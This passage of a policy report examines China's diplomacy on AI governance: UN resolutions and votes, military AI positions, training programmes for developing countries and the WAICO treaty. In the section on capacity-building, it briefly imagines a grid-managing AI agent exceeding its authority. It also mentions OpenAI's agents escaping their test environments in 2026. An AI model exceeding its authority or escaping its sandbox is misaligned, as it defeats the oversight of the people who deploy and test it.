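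China's diplomats reused parts of the American preamble but cut some of its language on harms and privacy. Both texts contain a sentence on the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI. The American version, from March, goes on to list discrimination, damage to reliable information, violations of privacy and accidents as harms. The Chinese version, from July, ends the sentence at "potential risks and challenges". Both texts also define safe, secure and trustworthy AI in nearly the same words, but only the American definition includes "privacy preserving". The word "privacy" appears nowhere in China's resolution. Some of this is ordinary shortening, since China's text is about half as long and has a different subject. But the Chinese government watches its citizens closely, so it also had a reason to drop the word, and we can't tell from the text alone which explanation is right.

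China's resolution also leaves out human control. It contains nothing about stopping, supervising or testing AI systems, although Ambassador Zhang Jun had asked the Security Council for a pause button a year earlier. China had just signed the American text, which covers testing and human oversight, so its diplomats could reasonably say there was no need to repeat it. But China chose to focus its own resolution on capacity-building, the subject for which it could expect the most thanks from developing countries.

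The call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" in China's resolution was already in the American one, though reporters in July treated it as China's addition. China moved the phrase from a long clause about cooperation among companies and governments into a clause of its own, addressed to everyone. Fu Cong also used it as China's addition. On the day of adoption, he attacked a rule, proposed by the US Treasury ten days before, that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and said American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. Neither resolution mentions export controls or investment curbs, and each government could accept the wording while keeping its own view of whether such measures violate it.

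The preamble to China's resolution expresses concern about "actions inconsistent with international law" that could hinder the development of AI. This reads like a softened version of China's usual complaint about "unilateral coercive measures", so China may have wanted stronger language. The softer wording probably made it easier for the United States to support the resolution.

Developing countries got few firm promises from either text. Technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" means the owner can set a price or refuse. China's resolution on capacity-building describes its joint laboratories, cooperation frameworks and some other measures as voluntary. Neither text includes a sum of money, a fund or a payment deadline. The American text refers to computing resources, which developing countries need to build their own models. The Chinese text doesn't mention computing power, but it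 is more specific about training courses and research centres.

The resolution also gave the UN a smaller role than China wanted. Fu told reporters that it was meant to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but the clause that uses the word "central" refers to the UN's role in development cooperation, which hardly anyone disputes. On AI capacity-building, the preamble gives the UN only "an important role". Chinese diplomats kept calling the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, though the Assembly had not agreed to that in July 2024. Clause 13, which encourages voluntary cooperation frameworks, was more useful to China. In December 2024, China set up the Group of Friends with Zambia.

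### What adoption without a vote proves

The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, which happens when the president asks whether members wish to adopt a text and none of them requests a vote. This shows only that no government objected strongly enough to ask for one. Some may have fully agreed with the text, while others may have thought it harmless or had no instructions from their capitals. The July resolution had over 140 sponsors. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, published in China Daily, wrongly presented that figure as the adoption result, "over 140 countries saying yes".

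Sponsorship is slightly more informative, because a government has to add its name to the text, but it commits that government to little. China co-sponsored a text about human rights and privacy without changing how it treats either at home, and the United States co-sponsored a text about technology transfer while it was tightening its investment rules. Roughly 70 members did not sponsor the American resolution and about 50 did not sponsor China's, but there is no reason to think that most of these members opposed the resolutions.

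Negotiators also reach consensus by removing contested points, so a consensus text usually leaves out the hardest disagreements. Neither resolution mentions chips, surveillance or loss of control, but this does not show that governments thought these matters unimportant.

Resolution 79/325, which created the Panel and the Dialogue, shows how the procedure can hide a state's objections. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that at the same meeting, in August 2025, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Washington was therefore willing to vote alone that day, but it let the AI resolution pass. Less than six months later, an American delegate called both new bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate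 and competence".

### What China and the Group of 77 obtained from the Compact and resolution 79/325

In a position paper for the Global Digital Compact in May 2023, China asked that the UN take the leading role in governing digital technology. The Compact partly met this request. In it, governments promised a dialogue and a panel with balanced geographical representation, but gave neither the power to make rules. Diplomats settled most of the details in closed consultations over the following year, so it is easier to compare the result with public statements by China and the Group of 77 than to trace a particular sentence to a particular delegation.

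The Group of 77 wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance, and it did well on membership. The limit of two members per country prevents American researchers from dominating the Panel, as they might if members were chosen only for their scientific reputation. China has the maximum of two members. Developing countries are also guaranteed a co-chair in the Dialogue.

The exclusion of military AI from both bodies suits China, which prefers to discuss weapons in disarmament forums. But the United States had written the same limit into its own resolution the year before, and other military powers had just as much reason to want it, so the exclusion was not a Chinese victory.

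China got only part of what it wanted in the Panel's mandate. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, China's delegate was still asking them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the experience of countries at different stages of development, according to the United Nations record. The experts can ignore that request, but the rule against recommending policy protects every government that wants to regulate AI in its own way, including China's.

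### The vote on the Panel, February 2026

The UN approved a 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote that the United States had requested. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China voted in favour, as did Russia, many developing countries and American allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report.

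This vote is the clearest recorded difference between the two powers on civilian AI, but it is weak evidence of China's motives. China gave up nothing by voting yes, since the Panel can't inspect a Chinese laboratory, and it joined the majority while the United States was nearly alone. It would probably have voted the same way whether it feared advanced AI or only wanted influence. The vote does show that China's support for UN bodies goes beyond speeches.

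The American delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty. She wanted the UN to limit itself to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been called, as did Mexico.

Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, but Ukraine supported the Panel and objected only to the expert Russia had nominated, because of his reported ties to a state-owned bank. Another 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Some delegations miss votes because they are small or have fallen behind on their UN dues, so an absence is weak evidence of a member's opinion.

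### A Russian draft divides the members, November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI had become one of the main subjects at the UN. General Assembly president Khalilur Rahman said that 128 delegations had raised it in the annual general debate, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations had spoken about AI than about climate change.

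In late November Russia submitted a draft resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue to the Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic questions. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) give 42 abstentions. Both rely on Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, so the UN's figure is safer. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December.

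Much of the draft resembles Chinese speeches. According to RAPSI, it calls for a central coordinating role for the UN, technology transfer, stronger digital sovereignty and a narrower digital divide. But the initiative was Russia's, and Kommersant names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, but not China, as co-authors. None of the three reports says how China voted. A yes vote would fit what Chinese diplomats usually say. China could also have abstained, though the reasons are less obvious: it has its own organisation to promote and little to gain from a quarrel over a Russian text.

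Opponents objected to timing and procedure more than to development. The European Union, through Ireland's delegate, complained that Russia's text strayed from what governments had committed to earlier. It also saw an attempt to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before anyone had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. It probably meant open-source AI, because Chumakov acknowledged that other states had accused Russia during the talks of giving open-source AI too much attention. He said the negotiators had removed the most contentious passages, and blamed the split on states that did not want to put help for developing countries first.

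Chumakov's explanation does not fit the vote count. The draft used the language of the Global South but won only 79 votes, so at least 55 of the Group of 77's 134 members did not vote for it. Zambia, which had sponsored both 2024 resolutions and leads the Group of Friends with China, abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue. Mexico voted yes but asked the sponsors to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given.

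Some of the division had little to do with AI. The committee took recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved, including one on sand and dust storms. But the AI draft had 57 votes against it, while the texts on international trade and on sand and dust storms each had three.

Kommersant quotes a line from the Russian draft that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life of AI systems, which is almost word for word the fifth clause of the American resolution of 2024. Sponsors can easily reuse agreed language from other UN texts, whatever they think of it. China's achievement in July 2024 looks more impressive beside this result, and more dependent on the United States, which then still wanted to negotiate.

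### Military AI

China abstained in November 2023 when the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, approved the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with eight abstentions. The resolution called the matter urgent and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, but it did not ban anything. The abstention therefore suggests that China was wary of moving the subject to the Assembly from Geneva, where the parties to a treaty on conventional weapons have discussed it for years.

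China was more supportive of a broader resolution on AI in the military domain. Lederer reported that in July 2024 Fu said some countries were considering one and that China was "in broad support of that initiative". The Netherlands and South Korea tabled it that autumn, and in December the Assembly adopted it by 159 votes to 2, with China in favour and Russia and North Korea against. That resolution also asked mainly for governments' views, and China sent a paper in reply. According to Lee's *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*, the same two sponsors brought a second resolution in 2025.

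China says that it wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons, but its definition of them is very narrow. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks it listed five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It works without any human intervention through the whole of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what people expect.

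If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count, the ban would not cover one that picks and kills its own targets but has an off switch or can tell soldiers from civilians. Few armies would want a weapon that meets the full definition, since it would be as dangerous to them as to the enemy. In 2022 China added a distinction between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which could allow the kinds that it and others are developing. This helps to explain how Chinese diplomats can call for a ban at the Security Council while their army buys more autonomous systems.

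Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the short call to action at the first, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. The blueprint included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Xi Jinping agreed to much the same principle with Joe Biden two months later. China therefore probably objected to something else in the text, or to the forum. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, with China and the United States among those that did not.

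None of these documents was binding, so the two China refused would have committed it to little. China also avoided US criticism, at least in 2026, because the United States had refused as well. China became less willing to sign as the texts became more specific, and this pattern is a better guide to its position than the general support for human control in its speeches.

Governments have yet to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* suggests broad support for some kind of action, but the Geneva talks' review conference ended in November 2026 without settling whether negotiations on binding rules will begin, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Because those talks work by consensus, China, like Russia or the United States, can hold up a treaty there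 without a recorded vote.

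## Training, computing power and access offered to developing countries

China's case for helping developing countries with AI is partly about safety. A government without people who can test an AI system has no good way to judge whether it is fit for use in a hospital or a power grid. But so far, China's programmes have taught officials much more about using AI than about testing it.

### How a lack of skills becomes a safety problem

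The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

A ministry that buys an AI agent to manage part of its electricity grid, but has no evaluators of its own, must trust the developer's tests, probably run in another language and on a different kind of grid. If the agent then exceeds its authority, the ministry may notice too late and have nobody who can work out what went wrong. Local evaluators would help the ministry test the agent, notice such failures sooner and investigate them.

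American and Chinese companies build almost all the leading general-purpose models. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the patent firm Marks & Clerk's summary of the Panel's report. The two countries together hold 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. This limits who can build frontier AI more than who could check it, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one.

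Many countries have more basic shortages. Only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, against 67% worldwide, according to figures that Okolo and Raji cite. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, according to an industry survey in Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a translation of an article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*. Governments in that position can reasonably care more about electricity and cables than about runaway AI agents.

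The safety argument justifies only some kinds of help. A country that receives chips, cheap models and courses on using AI, but no evaluators, has more AI that can fail and is no better able to detect the failures. The worst failures may also begin with the developer. Training in Zambia, for example, would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environments in 2026. Capacity-building can limit the damage where people use AI, but preventing a loss of control depends mostly on a few American and Chinese companies.

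### What China promised and delivered

Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented China's capacity-building plan at the UN in September 2024. Nearly 40 countries had already taken part in a first workshop that China and the UN Secretariat ran in Shanghai, according to *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024).

The *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) has five aims and ten actions. The fifth aim, safety, is fairly ambitious. Countries would jointly assess the risks of AI research and applications, and build compatible risk standards under the UN. But only the last action follows this up, with China offering to share its policies and technical practices in testing, evaluation, certification and regulation. The other nine are mostly about infrastructure, industry, education and data.

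The plan's only firm numerical promise was to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, and it is hard to tell whether China kept it. In May 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026) reported that the Group of Friends had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, for nearly 200 representatives in all. Three is well short of ten, but Chinese ministries and institutes also run courses outside the Group, and these may count towards the total. Fu did not mention any joint risk assessment.

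In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang made a larger promise at the Rio de Janeiro summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. China would offer 200 training programmes over five years under the name "Digital South", according to Emirates7. In December 2025, China's aid agency confirmed in a China Daily report that the programmes cover the digital economy as well as AI, so a course on online commerce could count towards the 200.

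A year later Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, also over five years, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This may partly restate Li's pledge, because 5,000 places spread over Li's 200 programmes would be 25 per programme, about the size of the courses China already runs. If the places were divided equally among the other 133 members of the Group of 77, each country would get seven or eight a year, which is useful for a small ministry but far too few to staff a national testing institute.

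Xi also promised to set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and to provide 30 countries with a weather-warning system called MAZU.

The AI+ International Cooperation Initiative openly promotes AI adoption. "AI+" is China's slogan for using AI in existing industries, and through the initiative China asks other countries to run similar campaigns suited to their own conditions. Fu listed its areas as public well-being, technology, industry, culture and talent, and did not include safety.

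Some of China's projects appear to have done real good. According to the *People's Daily* article, a Chinese smart-farming programme in Cambodia's Takeo Province raised annual income from rice and prawns from about $1,000 to more than $3,000 per hectare. The article also says that a Chinese system at a Thai mine raised efficiency by 16% and cut electricity use by 20%, and that Djibouti's main port uses MAZU to prepare for storms. The article cites no independent evaluation, and a Party newspaper is unlikely to report failures, but the Takeo programme would have helped farmers even if it had only doubled their income.

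A researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, writing for the World Internet Conference (2026), gives two more examples: smart mining in Tajikistan and "urban intelligent security systems" in Pakistan. The latter presumably monitor city streets. "Security" in a Chinese programme can therefore mean policing with AI rather than making AI safe, and such policing may worry the people under surveillance.

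The July 2026 plan from the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments has eight initiatives. LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists them as data, computing power, open-source AI, industrial use, talent, standards, safety governance and AI for good. One of the eight is about safety, roughly the same share as in the 2024 plan. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) interprets the plan as a to-do list for WAICO.

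The Commission also released ten case studies of Chinese cooperation abroad, its third such collection, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Tanner and colleagues describe them as success stories about AI applications in more than 20 countries.

China has been much vaguer about money and computing power than about training. The 2024 plan has no budget, and Xi promised places and centres without giving a sum. Summaries of the 2026 plan mention wider access to computing power but give no number of chips or hours of use. Training is cheaper to provide, and China may not have much computing power to give away because it has trouble buying advanced chips itself.

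### What the courses teach

The most detailed account of a syllabus comes from a two-week course in Shanghai in April 2026. China's science ministry hosted it for 21 people from 12 developing countries, including Ethiopia, Kenya, Pakistan and Indonesia. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026) names 17 of the lecturers and groups most of them by theme:

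- Applications and industry: 8
- Strategy and theory: 5
- Safety and governance: 2
- Standards: 1
- China's balance between development and security (outside the four themes): 1

Even the two lectures on safety and governance seem to have had little to do with dangerous AI. A Peking University professor discussed how AI is changing public administration, and a company manager spoke about managing information. The lecturers on applications included staff from the phone maker OPPO, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the AI developer MiniMax. No listed topic was about testing a frontier model, limiting what an AI agent can do or responding to an AI accident, though some lecturers may have discussed failures or misuse under other topics.

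A workshop in Shanghai in October 2025 for officials from more than 20 countries had a similar emphasis. *AI for all* (Bi, 2025) reports that one day's programme covered AI in health care, education and green development, and that Chinese companies presented their products. China's foreign ministry called the workshop a concrete step in carrying out General Assembly resolution 78/311.

Other courses dealt more directly with safety. In April 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026) taught AI and cybersecurity in Hong Kong to nearly 40 people from 16 countries and regions. Fudan's AI governance centre has run training on ethics and security governance for officials and researchers from developing countries, according to the Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). In July 2026 the centre helped set up a network of training institutions, which representatives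 of 19 countries and organisations joined.

The UN's economic and social affairs department ran a workshop with China in Hangzhou in May 2026 for about 20 senior officials from Africa and the Asia-Pacific. The agenda included regulation, coordination of government bodies and AI for small businesses, according to Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials*. The department's head, Li Junhua, said in the United Nations' *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop* that very few countries had rules for responsible AI in public administration. He warned that the lack of rules would make it harder for small firms to use AI and could slow development. Li was therefore also presenting good governance largely as a way to speed up adoption.

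On this evidence, the programmes mainly help countries adopt AI, and also cover some general regulation and cybersecurity. Learning how to organise an AI regulator is useful for safety, but an official would still need engineers who can test a model.

### The evaluation initiative

At the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched a project closer to what the safety argument requires, the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. Foundation models are large, broadly trained models on which developers build many applications. The Academy asked organisations around the world to pool their testing skills and benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models.

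The launch probably took place at a workshop on 8 July. Future Ethics (2026) published the workshop's agenda, which included test methods, global benchmarks and balancing evaluation with responsible development.

It isn't clear how much of the testing will be about danger. The workshop built on benchmarking by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that hosts the summit. The agency's standard for evaluating foundation models is for measuring their capabilities and performance, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. Evaluators decide what they need to know, prepare the data, run the tests and analyse the results, which they may then publish. They could use these steps to test whether a model helps people break into computers, or only to find out which model translates best. The second kind of test helps buyers, but governments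 would learn little from it about whether an agent will respect its limits.

Kenya has already taken part in a more direct form of safety testing, an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom to check how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The Academy's initiative is still a call for partners, but it could do as much or more, particularly if it let foreign evaluators examine Chinese models before release.

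### What developing countries ask for

Chola Milambo, Zambia's ambassador to the UN, spoke mainly about shortages at the May 2026 meeting of the Group of Friends, which Zambia chairs with China. He said gaps in computing power, data and finance could leave poorer economies further behind, and he wanted AI to serve Zambia's own priorities. "Capacity building is not a transfer, it is a partnership," he said, according to *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*, a China Daily article by Zhang (2026). The remark was a polite reminder that Zambia does not want merely to receive whatever China offers.

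African governments have also worried about AI risks, but mostly about ones other than loss of control. According to Okolo and Raji, the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 puts risks into four groups: environmental harm, system-level problems such as bias and poor data protection, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values such as disinformation and the loss of local knowledge. Courses on frontier models or steel production would address few of these concerns.

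China's closer partners emphasise access. In September 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a bloc that includes several BRICS members, said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. The bloc also promised joint action against AI risks. A separate declaration on AI cooperation deals mostly with infrastructure, talent and investment. It names the leaders of nine member states but not the leader of India, which is also a member.

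The broadest evidence comes from the written submissions to the Global Dialogue, in which governments ranked capacity-building above safety. Chinese diplomats could fairly cite this ranking as support for their programmes, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

The questionnaire, as the European think tank CFG reproduces it, asked for "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". Respondents could choose up to four themes, so a government could choose both capacity-building and safety, and the ranking doesn't show how many would give up one to get the other. Respondents were also choosing what to work on, which may differ from what they fear most. A ministry with no AI laboratory can join a training programme immediately but may feel it has little to contribute on frontier safety.

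Tanner and colleagues report a single ranking for rich and poor governments together, so it cannot show what the Global South as a whole wants. Governments also don't speak for everyone in developing countries. GSA (2026), in a civil society submission published by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, asked the Dialogue to work out how to implement moratoria on AI systems with unacceptable risks, and no Chinese programme offers help with that.

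The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that, after the Geneva meeting, the Dialogue's co-chairs wrote that countries should build "capacity, not access alone". Cheap models and product demonstrations would not meet that standard. The co-chairs added that gaps in skills and institutions affect which countries can govern AI as well as which can benefit from it.

### Dependence on Chinese technology

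Critics argue that China is creating customers who will find it hard to leave. Officials learn about AI from Chinese companies, then build public services on Chinese models. Their staff and software adapt to those products, so changing supplier later would be expensive. That would give the companies some power over prices and might give Beijing some political influence. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote in DigiChina's forum that WAICO could become a way to push developing countries towards Chinese technology. In her view, Beijing is betting on governments that can't afford the best American models and are tired of institutions they did not help to build.

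Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubted that Beijing would put other countries' independence ahead of its own political preferences. She pointed to Taiwan, which is training a language model on local data to avoid relying on Chinese ones, and found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the effort. Taiwan is an extreme case, though, because China claims it as its own territory. China would have little reason to object to a Kenyan project to build a Swahili model, for example.

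Chinese officials say that anyone can download many of China's models. Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) quotes Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government think tank, as saying at a Chinese panel in Geneva, "Open source is good for all countries." Officials from Zambia, the Maldives, Pakistan and Russia spoke at the same session.

China's offer of downloadable models is a strong response to concerns about price and losing access. A university that has downloaded a model can run it on its own machines and adapt it to a local language, and the developer cannot take its copy back. Most developing countries would otherwise depend on American companies, so having China as a second supplier gives them a choice and a better bargaining position. The United States now makes competing offers.

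The reply is weaker for the largest models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte per parameter, just holding the model in memory would take 2.8 terabytes, which requires a cluster of expensive chips. Many users in poorer countries would have to rent access from a cloud company, which could then raise its prices or cut them off. Smaller models are much easier to run but less capable. Users will also want newer versions, and Beijing may restrict future releases.

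Downloadable models also make the shortage of evaluators more serious. Anyone with a copy can try to remove its safeguards, and Schaefer noted that the risks of open release grow as models become more powerful. Openness would also let a government with skilled evaluators examine a model closely before using it in a hospital. Without them, the government would still rely on the developer's word and have no say in what the developer tests before releasing the next version.

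## The World AI Cooperation Organization: treaty, members and purpose

Most of the courses and projects that China has offered developing countries belong to Chinese ministries and companies, which can change or withdraw them. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would give the countries receiving this help a vote. It has a treaty, 38 founding members and a headquarters in Shanghai, but China was still setting it up in November 2026.

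### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A day later, Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) reported that unnamed people involved called it a response to the Global South's wish to close the digital divide. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

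Li spoke a month before the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In 2023 China had supported discussing a new AI institution within the UN. By the summer of 2025 it was clear that the two UN bodies would have no power to make rules or run programmes. China then proposed a body of its own while continuing to support the UN bodies.

Xi Jinping promoted the idea of a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. In June 2026, the Chinese government said it was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China and UN Secretary-General António Guterres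 attending, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xi announced the new organisation in his conference speech the next day.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through their ambassadors in Beijing, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. This brought the total to 37. According to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in November that there were 38 founding members, but he did not name the additional one.

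The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, making China the first. Russia's government accepted it in a decree published on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). No third ratification was known as of early December.

### Who signed and who did not

The fullest list of signatories is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards.

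| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
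| Latin America and Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Press counts by region differ slightly because some put Russia in Europe. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) gives 12 Asian and 10 African countries among the first 29, which matches SESEC's list when Russia is assigned to the same region in both. AsiaOne, SESEC and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* all name Brazil as a founder.

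The members range from rich oil producers such as Oman and Brunei to some of the world's poorest countries, such as Mozambique and Sudan. No member of the G7 or the European Union is on the list. Several signatories, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, have been under American sanctions for years and have few other sources of advanced AI. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa have plenty of other partners, so their signatures are better evidence that the offer is attractive.

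SESEC repeats a Chinese science exchange centre's estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's land and people. The estimate is generous on population, since ordinary figures put the share at about 40%. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of those people.

Most of the Global South has not joined. About 30 of the Group of 77's 134 members, counting China, signed the treaty, whereas more than 140 countries sponsored China's 2024 General Assembly resolution on capacity-building. Sponsoring a resolution costs nothing, but joining a treaty brings annual fees, so fewer signatories were likely.

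India, Bangladesh, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines are not among the 37 named signatories, although one of them could be the unnamed 38th. The Chinese announcements name only the countries that signed and don't explain why others didn't. India's absence is easy to understand, because it has a border dispute with China and competes with it to lead the developing world, but the other cases are less clear. Thailand is not on the list either, even though its prime minister addressed the Shanghai conference and congratulated the hosts on the signing, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Some governments may object to WAICO, and others may be waiting to see whether it does anything useful.

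### What the agreement says

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives the organisation four purposes. It should develop human-centred AI that is available to all, expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI, and deal with AI's risks. Article 3 limits its work to civilian AI and lists six functions:

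- matching supply and demand among members
- cooperation on capacity-building
- aligning AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- joint science and open-source development
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN process
- cooperation with other international organisations

The organisation has only two main organs. The Council, made up of the member states, makes decisions, and the Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual session, taking fair geographical distribution into account. It can also set up further bodies and working groups, and admit non-member states and other intergovernmental organisations as observers.

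The Council decides by consensus if it can. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, for example, 26 would have to attend, and if all of them voted, 18 could carry a decision. Magliveras mentions no veto for China or any other member. On paper, a large enough group of smaller members could outvote China, which they can't do in a Chinese aid programme, but they may be reluctant to outvote the country that hosts the organisation and probably provides most of what it offers.

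The first few members will have unusual influence. WAICO needs only three ratifications to begin work, so it could start long before most of the founders join. A Council of three could meet with two members present, and those two could take decisions if they agreed. China and Russia are on course to be two of the three. They could settle the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the first budget, and later members would have to accept those choices or gather the votes to change them. Magliveras fears that such a start would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement. China has good reason to avoid this, since a body run by China and Russia would appeal to few of the governments China wants to attract.

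Article 9 allows several sources of funding. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. That scale has ten classes of contributor and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay, so poor members should owe little.

WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and may earn revenue from joint projects. The Council has to approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. Depending on how strictly the Council applies this rule, a Chinese AI company could help pay for a body that advises governments on which AI to adopt.

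Any state may apply to join, and the Council decides on applications. The agreement sets no conditions about human rights, AI safety or anything else. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, though it must still pay what it owes.

The agreement does not define the chairperson's powers or specify what each country will pay, and leaves such matters to rules that the Council has yet to adopt. SESEC reported in August 2026 that WAICO was still deciding on its leadership and governance. China has announced no budget for WAICO, and the organization's future staff size and first projects are not publicly known.

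### No power over dangerous AI

The agreement's main wording on safety is in Article 2. In Magliveras's summary, members are to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. Neither loss of control nor frontier AI appears there, but the wording is broad enough to cover both, along with online fraud and job losses.

None of the six functions would let WAICO limit AI development, inspect a laboratory, demand information from a company or take charge after an accident. The closest is aligning governance rules and technical standards. Members could use it to agree on a common test to run on AI agents before a bank or power company deploys them, which would be useful. But according to Magliveras, members do not have to adopt any standard, and WAICO has no way to check compliance.

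Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore. This is possible but a long way off. He also imagines the UN's Scientific Panel drafting a legal instrument based partly on WAICO's work. For that, the General Assembly would have to change the Panel's mandate, which does not currently allow the Panel to recommend policy.

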